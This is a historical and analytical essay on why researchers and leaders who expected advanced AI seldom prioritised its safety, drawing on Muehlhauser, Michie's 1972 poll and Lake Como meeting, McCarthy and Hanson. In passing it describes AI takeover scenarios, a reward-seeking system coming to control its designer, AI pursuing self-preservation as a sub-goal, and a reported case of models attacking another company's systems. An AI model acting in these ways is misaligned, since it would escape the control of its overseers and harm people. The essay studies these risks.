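# Why People Who Expected Advanced AI Seldom Put Safety First, and Why Safety Advocates Seldom Convinced Leaders

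## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers have discussed machines as intelligent as people since the early days of computing, and some have asked whether people could keep control of them. There is a separate dispute about whether scientists, companies and governments will prepare for that possibility. Luke Muehlhauser addressed the second question in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on making smarter-than-human AI turn out well. He asked whether the world could trust its "elite decision-makers" to handle human-level AI without special efforts by people worried about safety. He had in mind the efforts that Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher, thought necessary.

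MIRI explained in *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (September 2013) that the answer to this question affects how much effort AI risk deserves compared with other problems. If leaders will cope without help, an extra researcher might do more good elsewhere.

In *Elites and AI* (2013), Muehlhauser answered the question "probably not" and gave four reasons for concern. Intelligent people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many who thought AI was close had not taken its safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled other large matters, such as the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might come suddenly, leaving little time to prepare. He also sketched an argument for hope, which he credited to Carl Shulman and did not endorse.

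The second of the four concerns is the odd one, because a scientist who ignores the safety of human-level AI while expecting it within twenty years seems to need a special explanation, while one who thinks it is a century off does not. Muehlhauser gave the point a single line. It also assumes that anyone who expects AI soon ought to find it alarming, but plenty of people have expected it soon and looked forward to it.

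### The terms

Elites are the people whose decisions shape how AI gets built or governed: senior scientists, company heads, funders, legislators and officials. These groups often disagree, so anyone who claims that "elites" ignored a warning has to say which ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. That same week a reporter asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, and he answered, "No, I don't have any" (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, 2026).

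Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Survey researchers need a more precise test, and they have chosen different ones. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked about unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system that could do such research but not physical work, such as laying bricks, would pass Field's test and fail AI Impacts'. Two experts who agree about the technology can therefore give dates decades apart if they are asked about different tests.

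AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, and they make most sense as probabilities by date. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts at about the time Muehlhauser was writing. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075. A politician facing an election in two years would not call that "soon", but someone who thinks the safety research will itself take thirty years would. Field warns that rapid progress may have made survey results from only a few years ago invalid.

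AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Muehlhauser's question mainly concerns harm from systems that their makers cannot control, a narrower sense that leaves out many reasonable worries. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, for example, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. But he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

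Takeover risk is the chance that AI systems end up in control of human affairs against human wishes. According to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* (2026), Altman described it to the UN Security Council in September 2026 as the possibility that "we could lose control of the future to AI". People might instead hand over decisions willingly and be content with the result, which would not be takeover. Takeover differs from extinction, and both are narrower than a "bad" outcome. Müller and Bostrom report that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but this is not an estimate of takeover risk.

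### Expecting, fearing and acting

A person can expect advanced AI soon without thinking it dangerous, and can think it dangerous without acting on the danger.

A small experiment from 2023 shows the gap between the first two. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists whom researchers select for their accuracy at prediction. Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, with a median estimate of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. "Powerful" meant better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery, at 0.12%, while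 the worried group put it at 20%.

The two groups still disagreed partly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups expected very capable machines to arrive, but they disagreed about how quickly anything drastic would follow and whether the machines would develop lethal goals. The participants were few and the organisers had picked them for their disagreement, so the figures can't be used to estimate how common either view is. They do show that careful people can comfortably believe both that powerful AI is coming this century and that it will probably be fine.

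Field's survey of 111 AI experts found that they tended to fall into two camps, one regarding AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of the whole sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone who believes both could expect human-level AI next year without fearing it.

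In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both statements. Perhaps they were thinking of catastrophes that could happen before AGI, or perhaps it is easy to agree that researchers in general should be concerned. Only about one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

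At the third step, the hard cases are people who accept the danger and help to build the technology anyway. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, his former colleague Evan Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) quotes both men and Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic and said that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more concerned. Marks can fairly say that he is acting on the danger, but an employee's beliefs don't establish whether the employer is acting on it too.

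In an invented case, three people in turn head a national research agency, and each declines an adviser's request to fund ten posts in AI safety. The first director thinks human-level AI is eighty years away. The second expects it within fifteen years but thinks its owners can switch it off. The third also expects it within fifteen years and thinks it may well escape control, but spends the money on faster computers because a rival country is ahead. A historian who had only the agency's budgets could not tell these reasons apart. A good lecture on recent progress in AI might have changed the first director's mind, but not the other two's, because they already expected human-level AI soon.

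Sceptics and believers can't always be told apart even by what they recommend. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, noticed in 2015 that the two groups were giving nearly the same advice. Both wanted a few bright people to work on the early parts of the problem, and neither wanted panic or bans. That overlap has since shrunk. By late 2026 Aaron Scher of MIRI was telling TVW that superintelligent AI built with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong", and Representative Yassamin Ansari was calling for a ban on it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

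### Two claims and four explanations

Muehlhauser worries that safety advocates seldom convince elites, and that safety gets too little early attention given how soon people expect advanced AI. These claims need to be examined separately, and judging the second requires some standard of how much attention would be enough.

"Convinced" is hard to define because the people whom advocates had to convince kept changing. Alexander recalled in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) that the usual reply around 2007 was to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in the risk. Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said publicly that they were concerned, and the reply became that no real experts in the field were. Advocates might count that change as progress or as proof that no endorsement would ever be enough. A leader's agreement also doesn't show who convinced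 him. A company head who now speaks of losing control may have listened to advocates, or may have watched his own firm's systems misbehave.

One claim can also be true when another is false. If advocates exaggerate the danger, then elites were right to be unmoved and safety may have had all the attention it deserved. Elites could also be fully persuaded, but too late. One commenter on Muehlhauser's 2013 post feared this outcome, since less time would remain for the basic research once the signs were visible.

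Four hypotheses could explain why people who expected advanced AI did so little about its safety, and each implies a prediction that the others do not.

Reasonable doubt is the explanation that people held back because the evidence for near or dangerous AI really was weak. Muehlhauser left some room for it in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), where he allowed that the challenge might soon turn out easier than the pessimists feared, as he thought had happened with research on ozone-destroying chemicals. If this explanation is right, doubters will change their minds when somebody demonstrates dangerous behaviour in a real system, and the change will last. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment had generally not been persuaded by theoretical arguments, but they said they would revise their forecasts if evaluators found an AI able to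 copy itself and avoid shutdown. However, the researchers calculated that settling this question by 2030 would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

People may instead accept the danger but put something else first, such as profit, scientific discovery or national advantage. If this explanation from competing goals is right, they will keep building while openly admitting the risk, and will slow down only once their rivals must too. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduced in *Elites and AI*, the economist James Miller described how two rival militaries might both go fast even if each would prefer that everyone go slowly. Coxon makes a similar accusation against the AI companies, that they profess deep concern while speeding on. President Trump fits this explanation less well. He told reporters that his worry was failing to "win AI", which is a competing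 goal, but he also denied any concern about extinction, so it is unclear whether he accepted the danger in the first place.

Salience is how readily a danger comes to mind and feels real, as distinct from how probable someone thinks it is. Low salience would explain inaction by people who would grant, if pressed, that the risk exists. If this explanation is right, concern should follow vivid events and well-known people more closely than it follows new information, and should fade when the news moves on. Alarm after a shocking incident doesn't test this by itself, because reasonable doubters should be alarmed too. Better tests are whether the concern lasts a year later and whether people react strongly to something that tells them little new. According to *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, concern had been building since July 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI's models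 had attacked another company's systems, but it peaked in September after Coxon's resignation post. That looks like an effect of salience, although an insider's testimony about what his colleagues believe is also information.

Field's least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety, which might support the same explanation. Only 21% of his sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry may have caused their familiarity.

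Institutional inertia is the tendency of organisations to go on as before because of their mandates, procedures and division of responsibility, whatever the people inside them think. This explanation predicts a long delay between leaders agreeing that there is a problem and anyone changing a rule or a budget, with the longest delays where the problem is nobody's job. In its 2013 inquiry, MIRI found hints of this in the financial crisis, when some risks went unaddressed because no existing agency was responsible for them. MIRI described that part of its work as shallow.

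The United States Congress now offers a more direct test of inertia, though the label fits only some of the obstacles to an AI bill. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), judges that such a bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. A presidential veto would raise the requirement to 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be pretty hard to reach at today's level of concern. These thresholds are a form of inertia because they can hold up a bill that most members support. The veto itself would be one man's decision, so advocates would need either to persuade him not to use it or to win enough votes to override it.

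## What believers in machine intelligence said and did before 2010

Muehlhauser complained that many people who thought AI was close did not take its safety very seriously. Checking this historical claim requires knowing when each person expected AI, how dangerous they thought it would be, and what they did in response. Many early forecasts survive, but records of all three for the same person are much rarer.

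In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name lukeprog (2012), Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of arguments up to 1993 that AI might be catastrophic. He later read many of the early forecasts in the original for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (Muehlhauser, 2016). He called both efforts incomplete, and much of this record depends on his research.

The evidence is better for 1972, when Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh University, organised a meeting on the field's social effects. Soon afterwards he published a poll of his colleagues. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*.

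### Eight people

Alan Turing expected thinking machines to take decades to arrive and then to surpass people quickly. In a BBC talk in May 1951, he predicted that by the end of the century computers would answer questions in a way that nobody could tell from a human being's, according to The Aperiodical's *I’ve re-recorded Alan Turing’s “Can Computers Think?” radio broadcasts* (2018). In another radio talk that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he said that once machines could think they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". But he was talking about something roughly fifty years away, so he is a poor example of someone ignoring a danger he thought was close.

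I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Michie as a wartime codebreaker, is a better test. In 1959 he guessed that if anyone managed to build a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years. He thought such a machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" would lead either to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. In 1962 he put the date at 1978. By 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years.

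lukeprog also quotes Good arguing in 1970 that even a small chance of such a machine arriving soon made it worth thinking about. Good wanted somebody to start an association to do this, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He did not trust the power switch as a safeguard, because a machine could recommend older men who had no fear of losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots. He wrote that people would therefore have to watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. Yet in 1982 he did not rule out building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of building an ethical one.

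The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he still argued for rushing to build them. He reasoned that a deadly virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would strike sooner or later, and that a bigger and more competent culture would have a better chance of surviving it.

The table sets these three beside five other people who often appear in histories of the subject.

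| Person | Expected date | On the danger | Action | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | Machines that answer like people by about 2000 (said in 1951) | Machines would at some stage take control (1951) | Raised the matter on BBC radio | The Aperiodical; lukeprog |
| Norbert Wiener | — | Published a paper on the "moral and technical consequences of automation" (1960) | The same paper | Powell |
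| I. J. Good | 1978 (said in 1962); about 1994 (said in 1970) | Utopia or extermination (1959) | Called for an association to consider safeguards (1970) | Muehlhauser; lukeprog |
| Herbert Simon | Machines capable of any human work within 20 years (said in 1960) | — | Contributed to a 1964 book on computing's effect on society | Muehlhauser; Powell |
| Marvin Minsky | AI "substantially solved" within a generation (said in 1967) | Wrote a 1984 afterword that lukeprog lists with works on machine goals that misfire | Contributed to the same 1964 book | Muehlhauser; lukeprog; Powell |
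| Hans Moravec | Worked out from when computers would match the brain's power | Intelligent machines "threaten our existence" (1988) | Argued for building them anyway | Muehlhauser; lukeprog |
| Vernor Vinge | — | Locking up a superintelligence would not work (1993) | Published the argument | lukeprog |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | — | Wrote on AI as a "positive and negative factor in global risk" (2008) | Co-founded MIRI | lukeprog; Muehlhauser |

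A dash marks a gap in these histories and does not mean the person was silent. This matters most for Simon, an early AI researcher who comes closest to the person Muehlhauser had in mind. He made one of the boldest forecasts of the period, but a gap in a timeline doesn't prove that he ignored the danger.

Good is the only one of the eight for whom the table lists a near date, a warning and a proposal for action. He took the matter seriously, so the complaint does not fit him well. But even his mid-1960s paper on the "ultraintelligent machine", which mentioned that the human race might become redundant, was mainly about how to build one, as Powell points out.

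### Two famous forecasts

The most quoted forecast of the period is probably not genuine. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Within months, the machine would reach genius level and then have "incalculable" powers. If Minsky said this, he expected something close to Good's explosion before 1980.

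Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it in print. According to two histories that Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. The article gives other reasons to distrust it. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

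Minsky's own account of what he had believed is also uncertain. He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing anything like this is from 1981, after the early optimism had collapsed. Nobody disputes that in 1961, at 33, Minsky said machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", or that in 1967 he expected the problem to be substantially solved within a generation. These predictions show he was an optimist, but a historian should still leave out the figure of three to eight years.

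In 1960 Simon wrote his best-known sentence, which predicted that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". It is often quoted without its context. In the same passage, he predicted that people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that depend on meeting others face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant human-level AI.

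That seems a little generous. Comparative advantage depends on who gives up the least other work to do a job, so people can keep it even against machines that could do everything. Simon's qualification therefore limits his expectations about employment more than his expectations about what machines would be able to do. It may still help explain why the forecast did not alarm him, if it did not. He described an economy in which people kept working alongside the machines and spent more of their time maintaining the system.

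### Researchers who expected a long wait

Minsky and McCarthy could not persuade even a research leader who debated them in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM machine could eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

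Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference where AI got its name, considered the danger of a machine takeover but set it aside because he thought it was distant. He wrote in 1963 that, given how stupid machines were and how hard they were to program for general problems, this was a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

No one can tell how many others agreed with him, because most early AI publications contain no forecast of how fast the field would move. Muehlhauser suspects that doubters published less on the subject, and people who expect something dramatic do have more reason to write it down. His own collection of forecasts has a further bias, since contractors working with MIRI assembled it and 18 of its 65 individual forecasts come from one close-knit group of 1990s futurists.

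The optimism also ended earlier than is commonly thought. Muehlhauser dates its peak to 1956–1973. After that, few experts expected human-level AI within the next few decades, partly because they remembered how wrong the first forecasts had been. The search for published forecasts found only three made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec.

Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was not an exception, because it was about "expert systems". Companies were buying these programs, which imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, such as configuring orders for computers. Senior researchers were already warning their younger colleagues against excessive claims, and in 1984 they coined "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. They were worried about the field's reputation and funding, not about machines taking over.

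### Michie's poll

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence, reported in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Of those who answered, 27% said it would take 20 years or less to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

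Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted how cautious these answers were. Sixty-three people answered, while MIRI's collection has only 11 other forecasts from before 1980. Their median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys of researchers. There seem to have been only five options, so someone whose estimate was 35 years had to round up or down. Even so, researchers in 1972 did not generally say that human-level AI was twenty years away.

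Other experts of the time were similarly restrained. In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) wrote that machines were "still remote" from anything comparable to human thought. They thought the social effects were worth studying anyway, because computer applications were becoming more influential.

Michie's respondents were less relaxed about where the research might eventually lead. Most expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life. But when Michie asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs, about half of those who replied called it "negligible", most of the rest "substantial" and a few "overwhelming".

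Michie reported the answers to the two questions separately and didn't say how many people gave each combination of answers. The published results therefore can't show that the field was full of people who expected AI soon, feared it and carried on.

Suppose, in round numbers, that a third of the respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years and that half saw a real risk of takeover. The share who held both views could be anything from zero to a third. It could be zero because a third and a half add up to less than the whole, and it would be a third if everyone who expected AI soon also saw that risk.

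The exact figure of 27% gives an upper limit of about 17 people out of 63. If the two opinions were unrelated, about half of those 17, or eight or nine people, would have seen a serious risk. There is no particular reason to assume they were unrelated, since people who expect a technology soon may be enthusiasts who see little harm in it, or may be frightened by how near the danger seems.

A longer horizon gives a firmer result. About 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years. If the same people answered both questions and "about half" means exactly 50%, at least 9% must have held both views, because 59% and 50% add up to 109%. If "about half" was really 41%, the minimum falls to zero.

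Michie also asked about an "ultimate" takeover without giving a date, so a respondent could reasonably expect human-level AI to take a century and still call the risk substantial. Michie reported no question about what respondents were doing about the risk or thought anyone should do. A full cross-tabulation would therefore show how many people expected AI soon and feared it, but not whether any of them had neglected the risk.

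AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* found it unclear whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell has since located Michie's questionnaire in the Rockefeller Foundation's archives. Michie had first given it to the guests at a villa on Lake Como.

### The meeting on Lake Como

Michie spent almost two years arranging the meeting, first approaching the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970. In April 1971 he promised to discuss "some very startling social repercussions", and his list of threats then included unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's intellectual self-image. He meant to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time it took place, from 11 to 15 June 1972, the title had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which no longer mentioned responsibility and could cover benefits as well as harms.

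Ten men formed the official party at Villa Serbelloni, the foundation's conference centre. Michie came from Edinburgh, Cordell Green from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. John McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. (Powell places him at MIT, but he had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963.) Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, came as "lay assessor".

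The guests came from a narrow range of fields for a discussion of society. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group "badly needed" social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's wife, Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist who taught at Strathclyde University, was also there. Michie had insisted that she was a genuine member of the conference, but Olson classed her with the other wives as a non-participant, and nobody recorded what she contributed.

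The reading was also narrow. Michie chose papers mostly by friends and colleagues, including Good's on the ultraintelligent machine, and two of the papers did not mention social effects. He did include Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT who objected to leaving computer scientists to protect the public from computers. The most searching paper was by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had left Edinburgh for Bristol and did not attend. Gregory argued that the important questions concerned the ethics of responsibility, and that nobody could settle them by measuring outcomes.

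Michie handed out his questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. Green then outlined the dangers the group had discussed. Powell found this outline among Michie's papers. People might lose their freedom as machines took over their decisions, or lose control because they no longer understood the systems they relied on. Automatic networks might run cities without regard for human values. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow a "democratic tyranny" with better means of watching, persuading and coercing people. The group also feared "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

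Michie described one of these dangers in more detail the following year. He expected ordinary computing to link the networks that controlled telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banking and hospitals. Later these networks would probably gain the ability to plan and decide for themselves, as a by-product of robots designed for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. This danger differs from the one Good described because it does not require any single machine to be cleverer than a person or to want anything.

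The group discussed having the state monitor and control access to large databases, to keep them from would-be tyrants. To guard against loss of control, they suggested auditing computer programs and researching programs that could understand other programs. They also listed many benefits, from computer aids for composers to an "overwhelming" contribution to science. They could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent machines into "mixed societies".

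They then signed a joint conclusion that committed them to nothing. They agreed that computing and automation would have increasingly important social consequences, but that it would take more time to develop machine intelligence "to any significant degree".

### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie had expected more than this. In his 1973 article he called the outline and the papers from the villa an early stage of a study that would take "a number of years". He asked for £4,000 to continue it for two years with the same group and outside experts on the educational and political questions, which he admitted the group had treated superficially. Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others.

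Michie tried to bring people together again at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. By then his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the only member of the group from outside AI. Michie began to look for what he called "broadening influences", and invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford fellow in history and politics, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government.

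In 1977 he raised the subject at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad. Sometime between 1973 and 1984 he also proposed an Edinburgh course that would cover the social side of AI. The only preliminary reading he recommended was the forecasting study by Firschein and colleagues.

Michie tried hardest to keep his colleagues talking about the dangers of AI, but he was also one of the field's firmest defenders. He believed that reason and technology were on balance forces for good. When Weizenbaum published a book in 1976 condemning AI researchers for not questioning their effect on humanity, Michie reviewed it and objected to its "demagogy". Even so, his colleagues weren't interested enough in discussing the dangers to come back.

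### Whether "too early" was sincere

Powell says the participants were being disingenuous when they claimed that 1972 was too early to speculate. She attributes the claim to threats to research funding and to their own hopes for what AI would do.

Part of her case is that they speculated freely. They filled in forecasts, listed dangers in detail and imagined societies of merged people and machines. McCarthy made a confident prediction when it suited him, writing in a speech he drafted for the meeting that with AI "we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". On that view, people should put off decisions about AI until AI could help make them, which would justify waiting however strong the evidence of danger became.

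The rest of Powell's argument is about funding. Faced with a growing number of requests to fund AI, Britain's Science Research Council asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. He recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's work. Powell argues that Michie knew this criticism was coming when he settled the agenda, and that he may have broadened the meeting from threats to threats and benefits because it was a bad time to publicize the dangers of his research.

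The dates fit this only loosely. Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, dated his survey July 1972, a month after the meeting. Michie wrote in a letter of February 1972, which Powell quotes, that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". The letter suggests that Michie was worried and defiant, but someone who still hoped to change the verdict could equally have written it.

Pressure over funding also applied more to Michie than to the others. A British research council had no power over IBM, Xerox, Mitsubishi or Stanford, though Powell notes that government money for basic research was getting scarcer in America too. If fear for their grants had kept researchers quiet, Michie should have been the quietest, because of all the participants he had the most to fear from Lighthill. Instead, he spent the next several years asking for more discussion of the dangers.

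Balfour's position is also awkward for Powell. Balfour was a banker with no laboratory to protect, yet he reached the same opinion as the scientists, writing to Michie that he was unsure the time was "yet right" for such an exercise. He may have picked up that opinion from them after several days in their company.

McCarthy may well have said it was "too early to speculate", but the phrase is weak evidence of what he thought at the villa. Powell takes it from a 2016 book by the philosopher Margaret Boden, who says on the same page that McCarthy refused to attend, which Powell shows to be wrong.

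The poll also supports the participants. If the largest group of researchers really expected human-level AI to take more than fifty years, they could honestly favor delay, even if it was also convenient. Michie wrote in 1973 that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's rate of development, and that he could only record opinions. He hoped that later technical progress would give the study a firmer basis.

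Powell is right that the group was inconsistent, and she has corrected the common belief that the founders of AI never thought about its dangers. But inconsistency alone does not show that they were insincere. A person can name six ways a technology might go wrong and honestly not know what to do about any of them, particularly when the technology does not exist. It looks worse for the participants that they did so little to find out. Michie offered them a modest study and a few more days of talk, which would have been sensible even if the danger was fifty years away.

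### How much of the complaint holds up

Many early researchers saw danger, although they are usually portrayed as never having thought about it. About half of those who answered Michie's question on takeover thought the risk was more than negligible, and the group at the villa wrote down specific dangers without prompting from outside critics.

It also seems that few of them acted. Good called for an association and Michie tried to organise a study, but both were mainly asking for discussion. Michie's archives show that he failed to get even that from his colleagues. But one organiser's archives can't show what every other researcher did, and some may have worked on these questions without leaving much trace.

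For most of the period before 2010, the typical researcher who neglected safety expected a long wait for AI, so the complaint is weakest where it says these people thought AI was close. Simon, Minsky and Good did think so in the 1960s, but roughly three-quarters of the researchers who answered a survey in 1972 did not expect human-level AI within twenty years, and after 1973 experts largely stopped publishing forecasts about it.

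Forecasts that advanced AI would arrive soon returned in the 1990s among futurists on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. They discussed the "singularity", a predicted break in history once machines surpass people. Muehlhauser describes them as a tight-knit group, and they moved in different circles from most machine-learning researchers. One of them, Yudkowsky, later co-founded MIRI.

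## The view that doubt and delay were reasonable

Good and Michie wanted people to discuss safeguards long before anyone could build a dangerous machine. Other careful people thought this was premature and gave detailed reasons. If those reasons were good, they fully explain the neglect of AI safety for as long as they applied.

### McCarthy's letter to Michie

John McCarthy wrote to Michie on 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting on Lake Como, and set out in eleven numbered points the position he meant to take there. This letter is better evidence of his views than the secondhand phrase "too early to speculate".

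In his letter, McCarthy wrote that people could probably make computer programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He did not know how long this would take, since it needed fundamental discoveries and perhaps another Newton or Einstein. He thought it might take five hundred years or only five. The letter therefore supports Minsky's later account of their shared estimate, at least on McCarthy's side. McCarthy also expected machines to pass human level soon after reaching it, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computer.

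Good had started from similar premises and concluded that the outcome would be Utopia or extermination. McCarthy was calmer because he expected programmers to choose what the machines would want. He thought a machine would not come to want freedom or power unless somebody deliberately tried to copy the complexity of human motives. He also thought it would be easier and better to program the machine to tell people how to reach their goals within set constraints.

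McCarthy did see one route to AI that might be dangerous. His own approach was to work out what intelligence is and program a computer accordingly, but other researchers might build a system that kept improving itself in ways no human understood. If its designer rewarded it by pressing a button, the system might control the designer instead of satisfying him, if that were easier. Safety researchers still work on this problem. In 1972 McCarthy set it aside because existing efforts of this kind were "too primitive to be dangerous", which was surely true at the time.

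He concluded that policy on human-level AI could wait, because once people understood such AI well enough to build it, they would know far more about the effects of different policies and could also ask the machine. He told Michie he rather doubted the conference would be useful.

The argument works if people understand intelligence before they build it. McCarthy feared that they would build the machine first and understand intelligence later, if at all. Today's leading AI systems are closer to what he feared, because developers train them by automatically adjusting billions of numbers and often cannot explain why the result behaves as it does. Asking the machine for advice has a similar weakness, because a system that has learned to manage its designer may give whatever answer earns the reward.

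The idea of leaving hard questions to AI is still current. In 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who write about AI's long-term effects, called it tempting to make sure superintelligent AI is aligned (that it pursues the goals people intend) and then rely on it to solve other problems. But they warned that some problems will arise before it can help. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) quotes the passage.

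### Hanson's case for spending later

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had once been an AI researcher, made a fuller case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He agreed that AI would eventually be a large part of the world and deserve a fair amount of effort. But he argued that people would know more about it later and would have more to spend if they saved their resources, so anyone who wanted to spend early needed a special reason.

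He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Those people could not have done anything useful, and founding an academic field to study nuclear war would have been absurd. Engineers plan for accidents that never happen, but they work from a specific design. To work out what follows if a particular pipe bursts in a nuclear plant, they need more than an abstract idea of a power plant.

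Hanson accepted that one scenario would justify early work. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might improve itself so quickly, and in such a concentrated place, that nobody could influence it once it had started. Because the date would also be unpredictable, the only safe time to prepare would be now. Hanson thought this scenario was possible, but he believed Yudkowsky and others overestimated its probability.

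Their disagreement was largely about what Hanson calls "lumpiness", the extent to which progress comes in a few big steps rather than many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it will arrive in one big step at a random time, the chance is 1 in 200 every year, including next year, and Hanson agreed that this is high enough to do something about. But if it needs thousands of small advances, it will take about two centuries, give or take perhaps 10%, and the chance of it arriving next year is practically zero.

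His evidence suggested that progress comes in small steps. In every academic field, the most cited papers receive only a small share of all citations. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from one period to the next. He admitted that AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, was a large single advance, but he thought it was no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

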